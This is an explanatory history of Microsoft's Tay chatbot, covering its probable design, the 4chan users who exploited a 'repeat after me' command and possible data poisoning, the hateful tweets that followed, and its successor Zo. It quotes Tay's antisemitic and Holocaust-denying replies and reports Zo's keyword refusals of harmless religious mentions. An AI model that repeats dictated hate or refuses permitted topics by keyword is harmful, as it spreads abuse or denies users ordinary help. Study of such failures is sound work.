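# Microsoft's Tay chatbot: the March 2016 shutdown and what it shows

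## What Tay was and how it was meant to work

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist and inflammatory messages. On 30 March Microsoft put it back on Twitter by accident and soon stopped it again. Writers on AI have cited the episode ever since, mostly in arguments over two questions: who or what caused the posts, and whether the takedown shows that an operator, the organisation that runs a system, can simply switch off an AI that misbehaves. Both questions depend in part on what kind of program Tay was.

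Microsoft credited Tay to its Technology and Research group and the team behind its search engine, Bing. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) names Fuse Labs, a Microsoft research group, alongside Bing. Tay's website, quoted by Snopes in *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), gave the chatbot's purpose as research on "conversational understanding". Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom it called the dominant users of mobile chat services in the country. People could talk to Tay on Twitter, where it posted public replies, and on two messaging apps, Kik and Microsoft's own GroupMe.

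Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a young American woman. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) gave its age as 19 and its tagline as "Microsoft's AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill". Tay used slang, emojis and animated images. According to Neff and Nagy, it could also tell jokes, share horoscopes, comment on selfies and play Two Truths and a Lie. A Microsoft researcher told a reporter that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment", and people on the project described it as having "positions on things". A chatbot that has opinions and is allowed to be rude can offend in more ways than one that books flights.

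### How chatbots produce replies

A rule-based reply is one that a programmer has fixed in advance for messages that match a pattern. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum created at MIT in 1966, worked this way, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes its best-known successors as rule-based too. For example, a programmer might write a rule that turns any message of the form "I'm worried about my X" into the question "Why does your X worry you?" If a user types "I'm worried about my exam", the program answers "Why does your exam worry you?" A programmer has to write every rule, and the program has no relevant reply to a message that matches none of them.

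A retrieval-based program chooses its reply by searching and ranking a store of existing sentences. Given the same message about the exam, it might find a forum post that said "exam tomorrow and I know nothing" and return somebody else's answer, "sleep first, panic later", word for word. Because a human wrote the reply, it can sound very human, but it can also be offensive.

A generated reply is a new sentence that a statistical model composes word by word, using patterns learned from its training data, the text used to build a system before its release. It might answer the worried student with "Exams are horrible, which subject is it?", although that sentence appears nowhere in the data. Today's large language models work this way. A single chatbot can use all three methods, as Microsoft's did.

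None of the three requires the program to change while people are using it. In online learning, new inputs alter the system's behaviour during use. A retrieval-based chatbot with online learning could store the student's reply and use it in a conversation with someone else the next day. A generative model could adjust its numerical parameters instead. A chatbot might also store the fact that the student has an exam, use it only with that student, and ask about it a week later. This is online learning too, but no other user would notice it.

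Data poisoning abuses this openness by feeding a system bad data so that its later behaviour changes. For example, a hundred people could answer every message about exams with the same insult until the chatbot began to use it on students who had done nothing to provoke it. Poisoning can also happen before release, if the public data that the developers collect already contains bad text. Getting a chatbot to repeat an insult once is not poisoning, because it doesn't change the system.

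### XiaoIce, the Chinese predecessor

Microsoft launched XiaoIce (Chinese for "Little Ice") in China in May 2014, almost two years before Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, by XiaoIce's developers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), describes it as a companion with the persona of an affectionate, funny eighteen-year-old girl. The developers measured its success mainly by the average number of turns in a conversation.

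The core of the system is a database of messages paired with replies. Microsoft took pairs from social networks, forums and news comments, and after the launch it added pairs from XiaoIce's own chats. It filtered out personal information, inappropriate content and replies that did not suit the persona. When a user writes something, the program first fills in missing context, for example by replacing "him" in "I don't like him" with the person's name. It then retrieves up to 400 candidate replies from the database. A ranking model scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the conversation so far and the persona, and the program picks at random among those above a set score. If it finds nothing usable, or if the user's message contains improper content, it uses a reply that an editor wrote beforehand, such as a suggestion to change the subject.

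The 2018 version also had a neural network that composed new replies, but Microsoft added this only with the fifth generation of XiaoIce, in August 2017. The XiaoIce of March 2016 therefore took its ordinary conversation from stored sentences. Retrieval alone also produced higher-rated replies than generation alone. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, human judges scoring replies from 0 to 2 gave retrieval an average of 0.87, generation 0.40, and a combination of the two 1.09.

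Yongdong Wang, who headed the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, wrote in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* that any two people chatting may be repeating a conversation others have already had, and that the task is to find it. He wrote that XiaoIce's store covered 51 percent of common human conversations, and that 26 percent of the data in its core chat software came from its own conversations with people. By 2018, according to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce retrieved 70 percent of its replies from its own past conversations. So XiaoIce did learn online, in the sense that its chats with users were filtered and then became material for later replies.

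Neff and Nagy extend this account to Tay, writing that both chatbots could store and search "conversation scenarios" and use them to rank possible answers. They cite Wang for the stored scenarios, but Wang's article is only about XiaoIce, and they state that they did not aim to show how Tay worked internally. Their summary is a fair guide to XiaoIce but weaker evidence about Tay.

Accounts of Tay also disagree about how many people used XiaoIce. Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, gave a figure of 40 million in his apology for Tay on 25 March 2016, as PCWorld reported. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and cite Wang, but Wang's article mentions only "tens of millions". In 2015, Digital Trends' *5 Things You Need to Know About Microsoft's Chinese Girlfriend Chatbot Xiaoice* had already put registered users at more than 20 million, drawing on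 The New York Times. Zhou and colleagues list 20 million active users for the August 2015 generation of XiaoIce and 150 million for the August 2016 generation. Lee's 40 million falls between the two, so the figures probably describe different dates.

The third figure, 40 million conversations, appeared in Peter Bright's Ars Technica article on Tay on 26 March 2016. It cannot be right as a total, because Zhou and colleagues count more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, and Wang gives the same number. Bright may have misreported Lee's figure of 40 million people, published a day earlier, as 40 million conversations. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) gives a smaller number, 15 million people, which covers only the social network Weibo.

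### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

Microsoft never published Tay's code or architecture. The company's account consists of a few paragraphs on Tay's website, staff remarks to reporters, and the statements it made after the takedown.

According to the website, Microsoft built Tay mainly from anonymised "relevant public data", along with "editorial" material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data, according to the passage quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. That passage does not identify the data or explain what the filtering removed.

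Microsoft also collected data from the people who talked to Tay and could build a profile of each user with a nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status. Users could ask the company to delete their profiles. Microsoft kept anonymised conversations for up to a year, as Inverse reported in *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016).

The company was vaguer about what Tay did with all this. It wrote on the website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and linked this to a more personal experience for the user. A developer told BuzzFeed much the same on launch day, in a remark that Walker (2016) quoted in the magazine Reason. This wording could equally describe a modest system that remembers one person's name and tastes or one that takes sentences from one person and uses them on another. After the takedown, Microsoft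 called Tay "a machine learning project" in an email that Snopes quoted, and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", but this does not show which kind of system Tay was.

Lee wrote after the takedown that Microsoft had built a lot of filtering into Tay and had stress-tested the chatbot before launch, but he did not describe the filters. According to Wired, no staff approved Tay's replies before they went out, whereas people had the final say in Facebook's assistant M.

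### What outsiders inferred

Tay seems to have had canned answers on some sensitive subjects, meaning rule-based replies that stay the same however a user phrases the question. The known example is Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Bright reported that questions about Garner and certain other "hot topics" drew safe, fixed replies. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* states as fact that Tay was designed with these replies, whereas *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3, says only that the evidence suggests it. The more cautious wording is better because users could see the replies but not any rule behind them.

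Nobody outside the company knows how long the list of such topics was, or whether staff added to it during the day. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed a run of nearly identical tweets condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming, and suspected that Microsoft employees had stepped in. Walker reported that when a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever text came next. This also looked like a rule, but Microsoft did not make clear whether a programmer had added the command on purpose.

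Observers made different guesses about how the rest of Tay worked. Wired, after consulting AI researchers, thought Microsoft had probably trained Tay with neural networks. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a scheduling-software start-up, inferred from XiaoIce that Microsoft continually fed Tay new text, including its own conversations with people. The technology blog Ftrain assumed Tay was a cruder program that copied pieces of users' messages into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them.

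These guesses conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can be trained with neural networks and still answer in sentences that somebody else wrote. XiaoIce did this, using neural networks to score how well a stored reply matched a message. Tay's behaviour on its first day somewhat supports the idea that it worked like XiaoIce. OnMSFT noticed that it sometimes repeated its replies, and The Mary Sue's *Microsoft's Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet* found it generally unable to follow a conversation beyond one exchange. A program that looks up stored sentences would tend to have both problems, but a weak model that generates its own sentences might too.

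Tay was probably built much like the 2015 version of XiaoIce, with stored replies, a ranking model and some human-written material added. It is still disputed whether users' own sentences were added to the stored replies that Tay used to answer other people.

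## From launch to final shutdown, 23 to 30 March 2016

Tay posted its first tweet, a greeting to the world, at 8:14 am US Eastern time on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Twitter encodes the time of posting in every tweet's ID number, and this tweet's ID gives the same time. *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, gives 8:14 am without a time zone. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives 1:14 pm, which matches if TechCabal, a Nigerian publication, was using Lagos time, then five hours ahead of New York.

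For the first few hours, the press treated the launch as a bit of fun. At 2:46 pm, Fortune published Vanian's article, which described Tay as a sarcastic millennial who kept cracking jokes. By then, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had probably found the chatbot.

Russell Thomas, a security data scientist, went through the 4chan threads about Tay for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), and gives the most precise times. He put the first thread, on the politics board /pol/, at 11:00 am. At about 4:50 pm a user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, and at 4:55 pm another posted instructions for using it. Thomas did not name his time zone, but it was probably Pacific. He labelled the updates to his post PDT (Pacific Daylight Time), and Know Your Meme puts the first thread at around 2 pm "E.S.T.", which is 11:00 am on the West Coast if the writer meant Eastern time in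 general. If Thomas used Pacific time, the thread opened at 2 pm Eastern, the user found the command at about 7:50 pm and the instructions went up at 7:55 pm.

That first thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay. A later account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's Twitter account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Thomas found plenty of enthusiasm in the early threads but no sign that anyone knew how Tay worked. People tried things more or less at random until someone found the command.

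Tay signed off at 12:20 am Eastern time on 24 March, according to the ID number of its last tweet, after sixteen hours and six minutes online. Several reports put the sign-off just after midnight. Wired reported that Tay went offline "by the evening", which is also correct on the West Coast, where it was 9:20 pm.

The abuse lasted about ten hours and twenty minutes if counted from the first 4chan thread to Tay's sign-off, or four hours and twenty-five minutes if counted from the posting of the instructions. If Thomas's times were in fact Eastern, the second figure would be almost seven and a half hours.

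Microsoft never said what time its staff noticed the problem. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a main target of the Gamergate harassment campaign, complained on Twitter at 9:31 pm that Tay was repeating abuse about Quinn, so anyone following the account could have known of the problem almost three hours before the takedown. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) embedded five of Tay's tweets from before the sign-off. All five were posted between 7:10 pm and 10:40 pm, according to their ID numbers. This is a small sample picked by a reporter, but it is consistent with an evening peak.

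| Eastern time | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet | Tweet ID |
| About 2:00 pm | First 4chan thread about Tay | Conversion, probably from Pacific |
| About 7:50 pm | A user discovers "repeat after me" | Conversion, probably from Pacific |
| 7:55 pm | Instructions appear on 4chan | Conversion, probably from Pacific |
| 9:31 pm | Quinn complains on Twitter | Tweet ID |
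| 24 March, 12:20 am | Tay signs off and stops replying | Tweet ID |
| 1:00 pm | Some offensive tweets are still online | Conversion from Pacific |
| 30 March, shortly after 3:00 am | Tay starts posting again by accident | Conversion from Pacific |
| By 8:07 am | Microsoft explains the return | Conversion from British time |

### A hundred tweets a minute

Tay's account had more than 96,000 tweets on 24 March, according to *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016). Over sixteen hours, this averages about 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute, though the rate must have varied during the day. A launch-day screenshot of Tay's profile on Know Your Meme shows a total of 7,140 tweets and includes two replies that are each four seconds old. The 96,000 figure excludes anything Tay wrote in private messages or on Kik and GroupMe.

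Almost all of these tweets seem to have been replies. In April, Heinz (2016) asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved Tay's output (*TayTweets Dataset?*). Stuart Shulman, the head of the data company Texifter, searched and found about 122,000 tweets by other people that mentioned Tay on 23 and 24 March. Some must date from after the takedown, when the news was spreading, so Tay probably answered most of the people who wrote to it.

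Follower counts are less well documented. Best Practice AI reports more than 50,000 followers within the first day, but the source of that figure is unclear. By 30 March the account had over 200,000. If both numbers are roughly right, most of Tay's followers followed the account after it had stopped tweeting.

Only a large staff could have approved every tweet before it went out. Suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds to read a user's message and Tay's reply and decide whether the reply is acceptable. At six replies a minute per reviewer, a hundred a minute would take about seventeen people working for sixteen hours without a break. Busy periods would need more. Users would also have had to wait for replies, although Tay was meant for banter.

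Noticing abuse takes far less work than checking every tweet. If one tweet in 500 was grossly offensive (an invented figure), one person reading six random tweets a minute would find one about every hour and a half. Searching the account for the word "Hitler" would have been even faster. The volume of tweets would therefore be a poor excuse for failing to notice the abuse for several hours, if that is what happened, even though it made checking each tweet impractical.

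### What the offensive posts contained

The posts that reporters quoted most were antisemitic. Tay praised Hitler and wrote that it hated Jews. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "it was made up". A screenshot of that reply is timestamped 10:25 pm. Twitter showed times in the viewer's own time zone, so this might not be Eastern time, but it can't be Pacific, because Tay was already offline by 10:25 pm Pacific.

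Many of the others repeated conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an exchange that Reuters quoted, a user blamed the attacks on Jews, and Tay wrote "Okay" and repeated the claim. At other times it blamed President George W. Bush. Tay also attacked women, in general and by name. It called feminism a cancer after a user did, and wrote that feminists should die and burn in hell. It repeated abuse about Quinn and denied that Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former Olympic champion, was a real woman. It also made crude sexual remarks.

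Press reports often put Tay's support for Donald Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, on the same list. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* quoted a reply in which Tay said it had heard people say that Trump "gets the job done". A company might well not want its chatbot to endorse candidates, but this is a different problem from Holocaust denial. Other replies were closer to nonsense. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

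New America pointed out that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi implied a more coherent ideology than it had. In its view, Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with other words, but had no knowledge of the event or of why people argue about it. Tay's Twitter account also condemned Gamergate, and Snopes preserved a tweet that praised the "fantastic piece of art" in a user's picture.

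Microsoft never published a count of the offensive posts, and reporters gave examples rather than totals. A thousand would have been about one percent of Tay's output. The share that users dictated through "repeat after me" is also disputed, and *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) argues that it was nearly all of them.

### Deletions and signs of editing before the takedown

Microsoft seems to have tried smaller measures before it took Tay offline. Know Your Meme, relying on a site named SocialHax, reports that the company deleted racist tweets and altered Tay's ability to learn "throughout the day". The claim about deletions is easier to believe, because outsiders could see that a tweet had disappeared but not whether Microsoft had changed how Tay learned.

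The best-known sign of editing is the run of near-identical tweets against Gamergate that made Abby Ohlheiser suspect staff intervention. Thomas, in Exploring Possibility Space, attributed the same behaviour to a rule against trolling that Microsoft had built in. Both explanations fit what users saw. Tay already had fixed replies about Eric Garner, so a fixed reply about Gamergate could have been there from the start. A tweet from the morning that answered a question about Gamergate differently would suggest that staff had intervened, but nobody has produced one.

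A rule of this kind would also have been narrow. Tay condemned Gamergate but still repeated abuse about Quinn, the main target of Gamergate's supporters. A rule that looked for the campaign's name would have missed an insult that mentioned only Quinn.

Some users protested against the suspected editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. They complained that Tay had lost its ability to learn and develop, and some called the changes censorship. The writer Oliver Campbell argued on Twitter the next morning that the chatbot had worked fine to begin with. Users of /pol/ drew Tay as a young woman in Nazi clothing with a Microsoft logo in her hair, so at least some of Tay's defenders came from the board whose users had set out to corrupt it. The character became more popular after the changes.

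### What the takedown stopped

Tay's last tweet read "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Microsoft also put a banner on Tay's website announcing that Tay was "going offline for a while to absorb it all". Both messages kept up the persona, and neither mentioned the offensive posts. A follower who had missed the evening's tweets could have thought the break was planned. Later on Thursday, a spokesperson told reporters that Microsoft had taken Tay offline because some users were abusing it.

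The takedown ended Tay's conversations at once. Reuters sent the account a private message on Thursday and received an automatic reply saying that Tay was away and would return soon. The Twitter account stayed open, and people could still read what Tay had written.

Removing the old tweets took longer. Reuters, citing technology news sites, wrote that "a handful" had gone, whereas Snopes said "many" of the more offensive ones had been removed. Hernandez found several still online on 24 March, as did BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users* at 10 am Pacific time, more than twelve hours after the sign-off. TechRadar thought Microsoft had deleted "the vast majority" of Tay's tweets. That may be true of the offensive ones, but it can't be true of the whole account, which still showed over 96,000 tweets that day.

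Microsoft could not delete other people's screenshots. The most familiar set came from a user called Gerry, who joked that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under a day. The Verge reproduced Gerry's tweet in an article, now copied in the AI Incident Database, and Reuters also embedded the tweet. The tweet's ID number shows that it was posted at 1:56 am, an hour and a half after Tay had stopped posting. Many people who know Tay's tweets must have first seen them after the chatbot went offline.

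Screenshots are also weaker evidence than the tweets themselves. A screenshot may leave out the message that prompted Tay's reply, and Thomas warned that he could not vouch for images that trolls had posted. Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson declined to confirm that any of the tweets were genuine.

### The accidental return

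In his apology of 25 March, Lee wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay was back five days later, on Wednesday 30 March. Thomas, quoted in The Loop's *Microsoft’s troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016), put its return shortly after midnight Pacific time, or 3 am Eastern. Hill also gave about 3 am in *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*.

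No one reported racist messages from Tay this time. Tay wrote that it was smoking kush, a kind of cannabis, in front of the police. It posted a photograph of the actor Jim Carrey at a computer and called itself "the lamest piece of technology". Then it began repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second.

Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) traced the repetition to Tay tweeting at itself and instantly replying. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the sentence was an automatic response to anyone who sent Tay too many messages. Together, these accounts suggest a possible loop. If someone wrote too often, Tay would send the warning in a tweet containing its own username. The program would treat that tweet as a new message to Tay, detect that the sender was writing too fast, and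 send the warning again, with nothing in the exchange to stop the cycle.

So many people saw these tweets because Tay had addressed them to itself. Twitter normally showed a reply only to users who followed both the sender and the account named at the start of the reply. When Tay replied to itself, all its followers met that condition. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, wrote that the tweets took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Other accounts received them directly. Gadgets 360's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* reported that Tay had sent the sentence to hundreds of profiles, and MacSurfer's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* reported that the tweets also bombarded people who unfollowed the account.

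Thomas counted over 4,200 tweets from Tay in 15 minutes, or about 280 a minute, nearly three times its average on launch day. The account then stopped tweeting and became private, so only approved followers could see it.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter for a short time during testing, and that the chatbot was staying offline while Microsoft made adjustments. Meyer credited the explanation to CNBC. Bolton's *TayTweets* (2016) reported it by 8:07 am Eastern, about five hours after Tay's return began. The Daily Dot's *Microsoft reactivates Twitter bot 'Tay'* (2016) first reported the return as deliberate, then added a correction at 11:10 am.

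Thomas thought instead that somebody had hacked the account. He argued that the new tweets did not resemble the old ones in style or structure, and the last was an image of binary code that spelled out "u suck". Hill found this evidence compelling. The Loop also reported that the account had been flagged as hacked and locked, without identifying who had flagged it.

Microsoft's explanation is more likely. A program stuck replying to itself would produce thousands of identical tweets without a hacker, and Tay's comedy writers might have supplied the rude joke in binary. Microsoft also had little reason to invent a mistake of its own when it could have blamed an intruder. Thomas formed his view from the tweets alone, on the morning Tay returned.

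Microsoft did not say why a test version had access to the public account, whether a person or an automated process made the connection, or what changes it had made to Tay since the takedown. It is also unclear who ended the loop. The switch to a private account suggests that Microsoft stepped in, since an account's owner controls that setting, but Twitter may have acted first.

### The missing tweets

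Once the account was private, the public could no longer see Tay's tweets. SiliconANGLE reported on 30 March that all of them had been deleted, while Snopes wrote the next day only that they were no longer visible. Shulman searched in April, found none from Tay's own account, and supposed that Microsoft had deleted them all. Heinz had thought they might still exist behind the privacy setting, out of reach of the usual collection tools. Another member of the mailing list found some snapshots of the account in the Internet Archive, beginning on 24 March.

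Heinz also saw that this would make later research harder. News articles and screenshots preserve the most inflammatory tweets, which are a tiny fraction of the total, and usually omit the messages that Tay was answering. Researchers also need the ordinary tweets to see how Tay's replies changed between the morning and evening of 23 March.

A few days later, in the magazine Prospect, the columnist Sam Leith asked for the same material and argued that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay back online (Leith, 2016, *Leith on life*). He accepted that Tay's tweets did not represent humanity, or even Twitter, because they reflected the people who had chosen to talk to it. But he thought those people mostly wanted attention, and that the tweets therefore recorded what they considered most taboo. Researchers could sort the 96,000 tweets by type of abuse and compare them with what the same users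 did elsewhere.

It is a reasonable case for publishing the tweets, but an archive that included the users' messages would have served Leith's purpose without running the chatbot again. Microsoft released neither the archive nor Tay, and in December 2016 it launched a different chatbot, Zo.

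## Microsoft's account: a coordinated attack on an overlooked weakness

Microsoft's explanation of the posts is that a group of users deliberately attacked Tay and succeeded because the developers had overlooked one weakness. The company did not offer this explanation at first. In a statement that *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted at 11:07 am Eastern time on 24 March, it said only that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and that it was making adjustments. Snopes preserved a longer version, which added that the responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". Neither version mentioned an attack, and anyone reading them would have supposed that Tay was learning bad behaviour from the users it talked to.

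Later that day, Microsoft issued a different statement, which TechRadar added to its article as an update and AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) also carried. It blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Commenting was nearly all that Tay did on Twitter, so Microsoft had not identified a particular fault with this phrase, nor did it admit one.

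Peter Lee went further in *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's apology of Friday 25 March. He called the "effort" an "attack" and wrote that the people behind it had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its makers did not intend. Microsoft's account had therefore changed since Thursday, from users misusing a working chatbot to users finding a defect in it.

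### The case for Microsoft's version

In Microsoft's account, hostile people searched for a way to exploit Tay and found one that the developers had not closed. Software companies routinely release products with flaws that their testers missed, and Microsoft sees Tay in much the same way. If a bank tests a payment app for months and a gang then finds an odd sequence of taps that empties other people's accounts, the bank is responsible for the flaw, but it doesn't follow that the bank skipped its tests or that the app was bound to fail.

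Much of the record is consistent with Microsoft's account. Users of 4chan searched for hours before they found "repeat after me". "Coordinated" is a fair description of the evening, when people had shared instructions and a shared aim, though it overstates how organized they were in the afternoon. Microsoft also had some grounds for confidence before the launch, because XiaoIce had been running in China for almost two years and Rinna, a similar chatbot in Japan, for eight months.

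The comparison with China is weaker than Lee made it look. Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, where local watchdogs would probably shut down anyone who tried to corrupt it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also told Quartz in September 2016 that "the social conversation in China is different". Censorship can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft also counted Rinna, its Japanese chatbot, as a success, and Japan has no comparable censorship. But neither chatbot had shown the company what would happen on American Twitter. Lee called Tay a first attempt to learn whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment".

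### What Lee claimed in the apology

Besides the filtering and the stress tests, Lee wrote that Microsoft had run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" before the launch. He gave no numbers, results or examples for any of this work. The fixed replies about Eric Garner suggest that some filtering existed, but it appeared to Ingram that the company had installed no automated filters for racist labels and common swear words. Lee and Ingram could both be right, because Microsoft had filtered the public data from which it built Tay, and Lee may have been counting that work. Filtering that data would not stop a user from dictating a slur after the launch.

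Lee wrote that Microsoft ran the stress tests "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A tester with that goal might ask Tay for a joke, send it a photo or complain about a bad day, rather than try to make it praise Hitler. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses", so perhaps somebody did try, but he did not describe those preparations either.

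He called the gap in them "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but never said what it was. The BBC's *Tay* and Vanian both noted the omission at the time. Microsoft had a decent reason for it in March 2016, since companies commonly keep quiet about a flaw until they have fixed it. Microsoft still meant to bring Tay back, its engineers were working on the flaw, and XiaoIce and Rinna may have had the same one. This reason was weaker by July 2017, when BuzzFeed News reported that it had asked Microsoft how Tay worked and been told that this was "part of the special sauce".

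Nadella came closest to naming the weakness in the Quartz interview, where he spoke of a "concerted attack" on Tay and said that AI has to withstand a "corpus attack", a form of data poisoning. He compared this to a DDoS attack, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until it fails. Data poisoning exploits a different weakness from "repeat after me". However, Nadella was answering a general question about AI security and did not say outright that users had poisoned Tay's data.

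Microsoft's defence depends on which weakness it overlooked. A careful team might well have missed one forgotten command. But if Microsoft overlooked the danger of letting strangers on Twitter supply the sentences Tay used with other people, the fault lay in the basic design, and critics argue that anyone could have foreseen the result.

Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", so he took blame only for a failure of foresight. He did not mention how long the offensive posts had gone on, who was watching the account, or why Tay kept posting until after midnight. Even so, he conceded more than the company had the day before, when it blamed only users.

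His condition for Tay's return, that Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, was demanding because it covered attacks nobody had tried yet, not just the one a repair would address. On 30 March, a few hours after the accidental return, Nadella told Microsoft's developer conference that bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks," he said, and Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* reported that Microsoft was taking it back to the "drawing board". Microsoft never relaunched Tay.

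Lee also argued for public releases in general. Developers have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", he wrote, because they cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. His argument has some merit, because volunteers in a user study have little reason to try to make a chatbot deny the Holocaust, whereas 4chan users did it for fun. But Microsoft could have exposed Tay to many people in private chats before letting it post in public. Nadella raised a similar possibility in September, when he asked whether a company should launch "in a different corpus first and watch".

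In the same interview he defended Tay by saying that it was a prototype, unlike Windows 10. He complained that the media no longer distinguished between prototypes and released products, but the people Tay insulted had no reason to make that distinction either.

### Zo, the cautious successor

Zo first appeared on Kik, in December 2016. In its account of the launch, Microsoft wrote that Zo ran on the same technology as XiaoIce and Rinna, learned from its conversations with people, and had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". So Microsoft still let its chatbot learn from users, but it had changed the platform and the subjects the bot could discuss. Kik had no public timeline for trolls to fill with Nazi slogans, although Microsoft later put Zo on Twitter as well.

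Bloomberg tested Zo's restrictions at the launch. According to *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo would not discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter, whether Donald Trump was racist or whether Hillary Clinton was a crook. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, reported another reply about Trump: "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." After Zo had turned down politics four times, the Bloomberg reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle. When Bloomberg sent an animated image of Hitler, Zo avoided trouble only because it could not read that type of file.

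The restrictions also caught harmless messages. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes its writer's conversations with Zo over more than a year, until July 2018. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and a question about what had happened, but answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah, yet gave a friendly answer to "We have church on Sunday". If the writer persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

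This pattern suggests that certain words triggered a refusal regardless of the rest of the sentence. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" was among them. It told Quartz that it was still refining Zo's boundaries, and some of the reactions softened soon after the writer asked for comment. The headline's claim that Zo was worse than Tay is hard to accept, since Tay had publicly denied the Holocaust. But many of Tay's worst replies went to people who had tried to provoke them, while Zo's refusals went to teenagers who had only mentioned their religion.

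The restrictions did not keep Zo from giving offence either. In July 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in only its fourth message, that the Quran was "very violent", although the reporter had asked about healthcare. Blocking certain words in users' messages would not have prevented the remark, because the reporter had not mentioned religion. When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo gave an opinion on his capture. Microsoft replied that such answers were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. It said it objected to them because they would not encourage people to keep chatting.

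Microsoft also told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. Zo shared what the reporter called a "technological backbone" with Tay, so a chatbot related to Tay could make an offensive remark without being attacked. Microsoft's account of Tay could still be right, since an attack may well explain why Tay produced an evening of Nazi slogans and Zo one remark about the Quran. But Zo's remark makes it less likely that a single overlooked weakness was the only thing wrong with Tay. Microsoft withdrew Zo from one platform after another during 2019, ending with GroupMe in September.

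### What changed at Microsoft, and whether Tay was the reason

Microsoft executives have said that Tay had a considerable influence on the company. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* in 2017, Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that Microsoft needed to be able to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Diana Kelley, a senior cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, said in July 2019 that learning from Tay had been "a really important part" of expanding a team's knowledge. Fortune (2023) suggested that the failure may even have helped Microsoft get ahead of Google in AI search. In these remarks, neither Nadella nor Kelley named a decision that Microsoft would have made differently without Tay, though they may be right about its influence.

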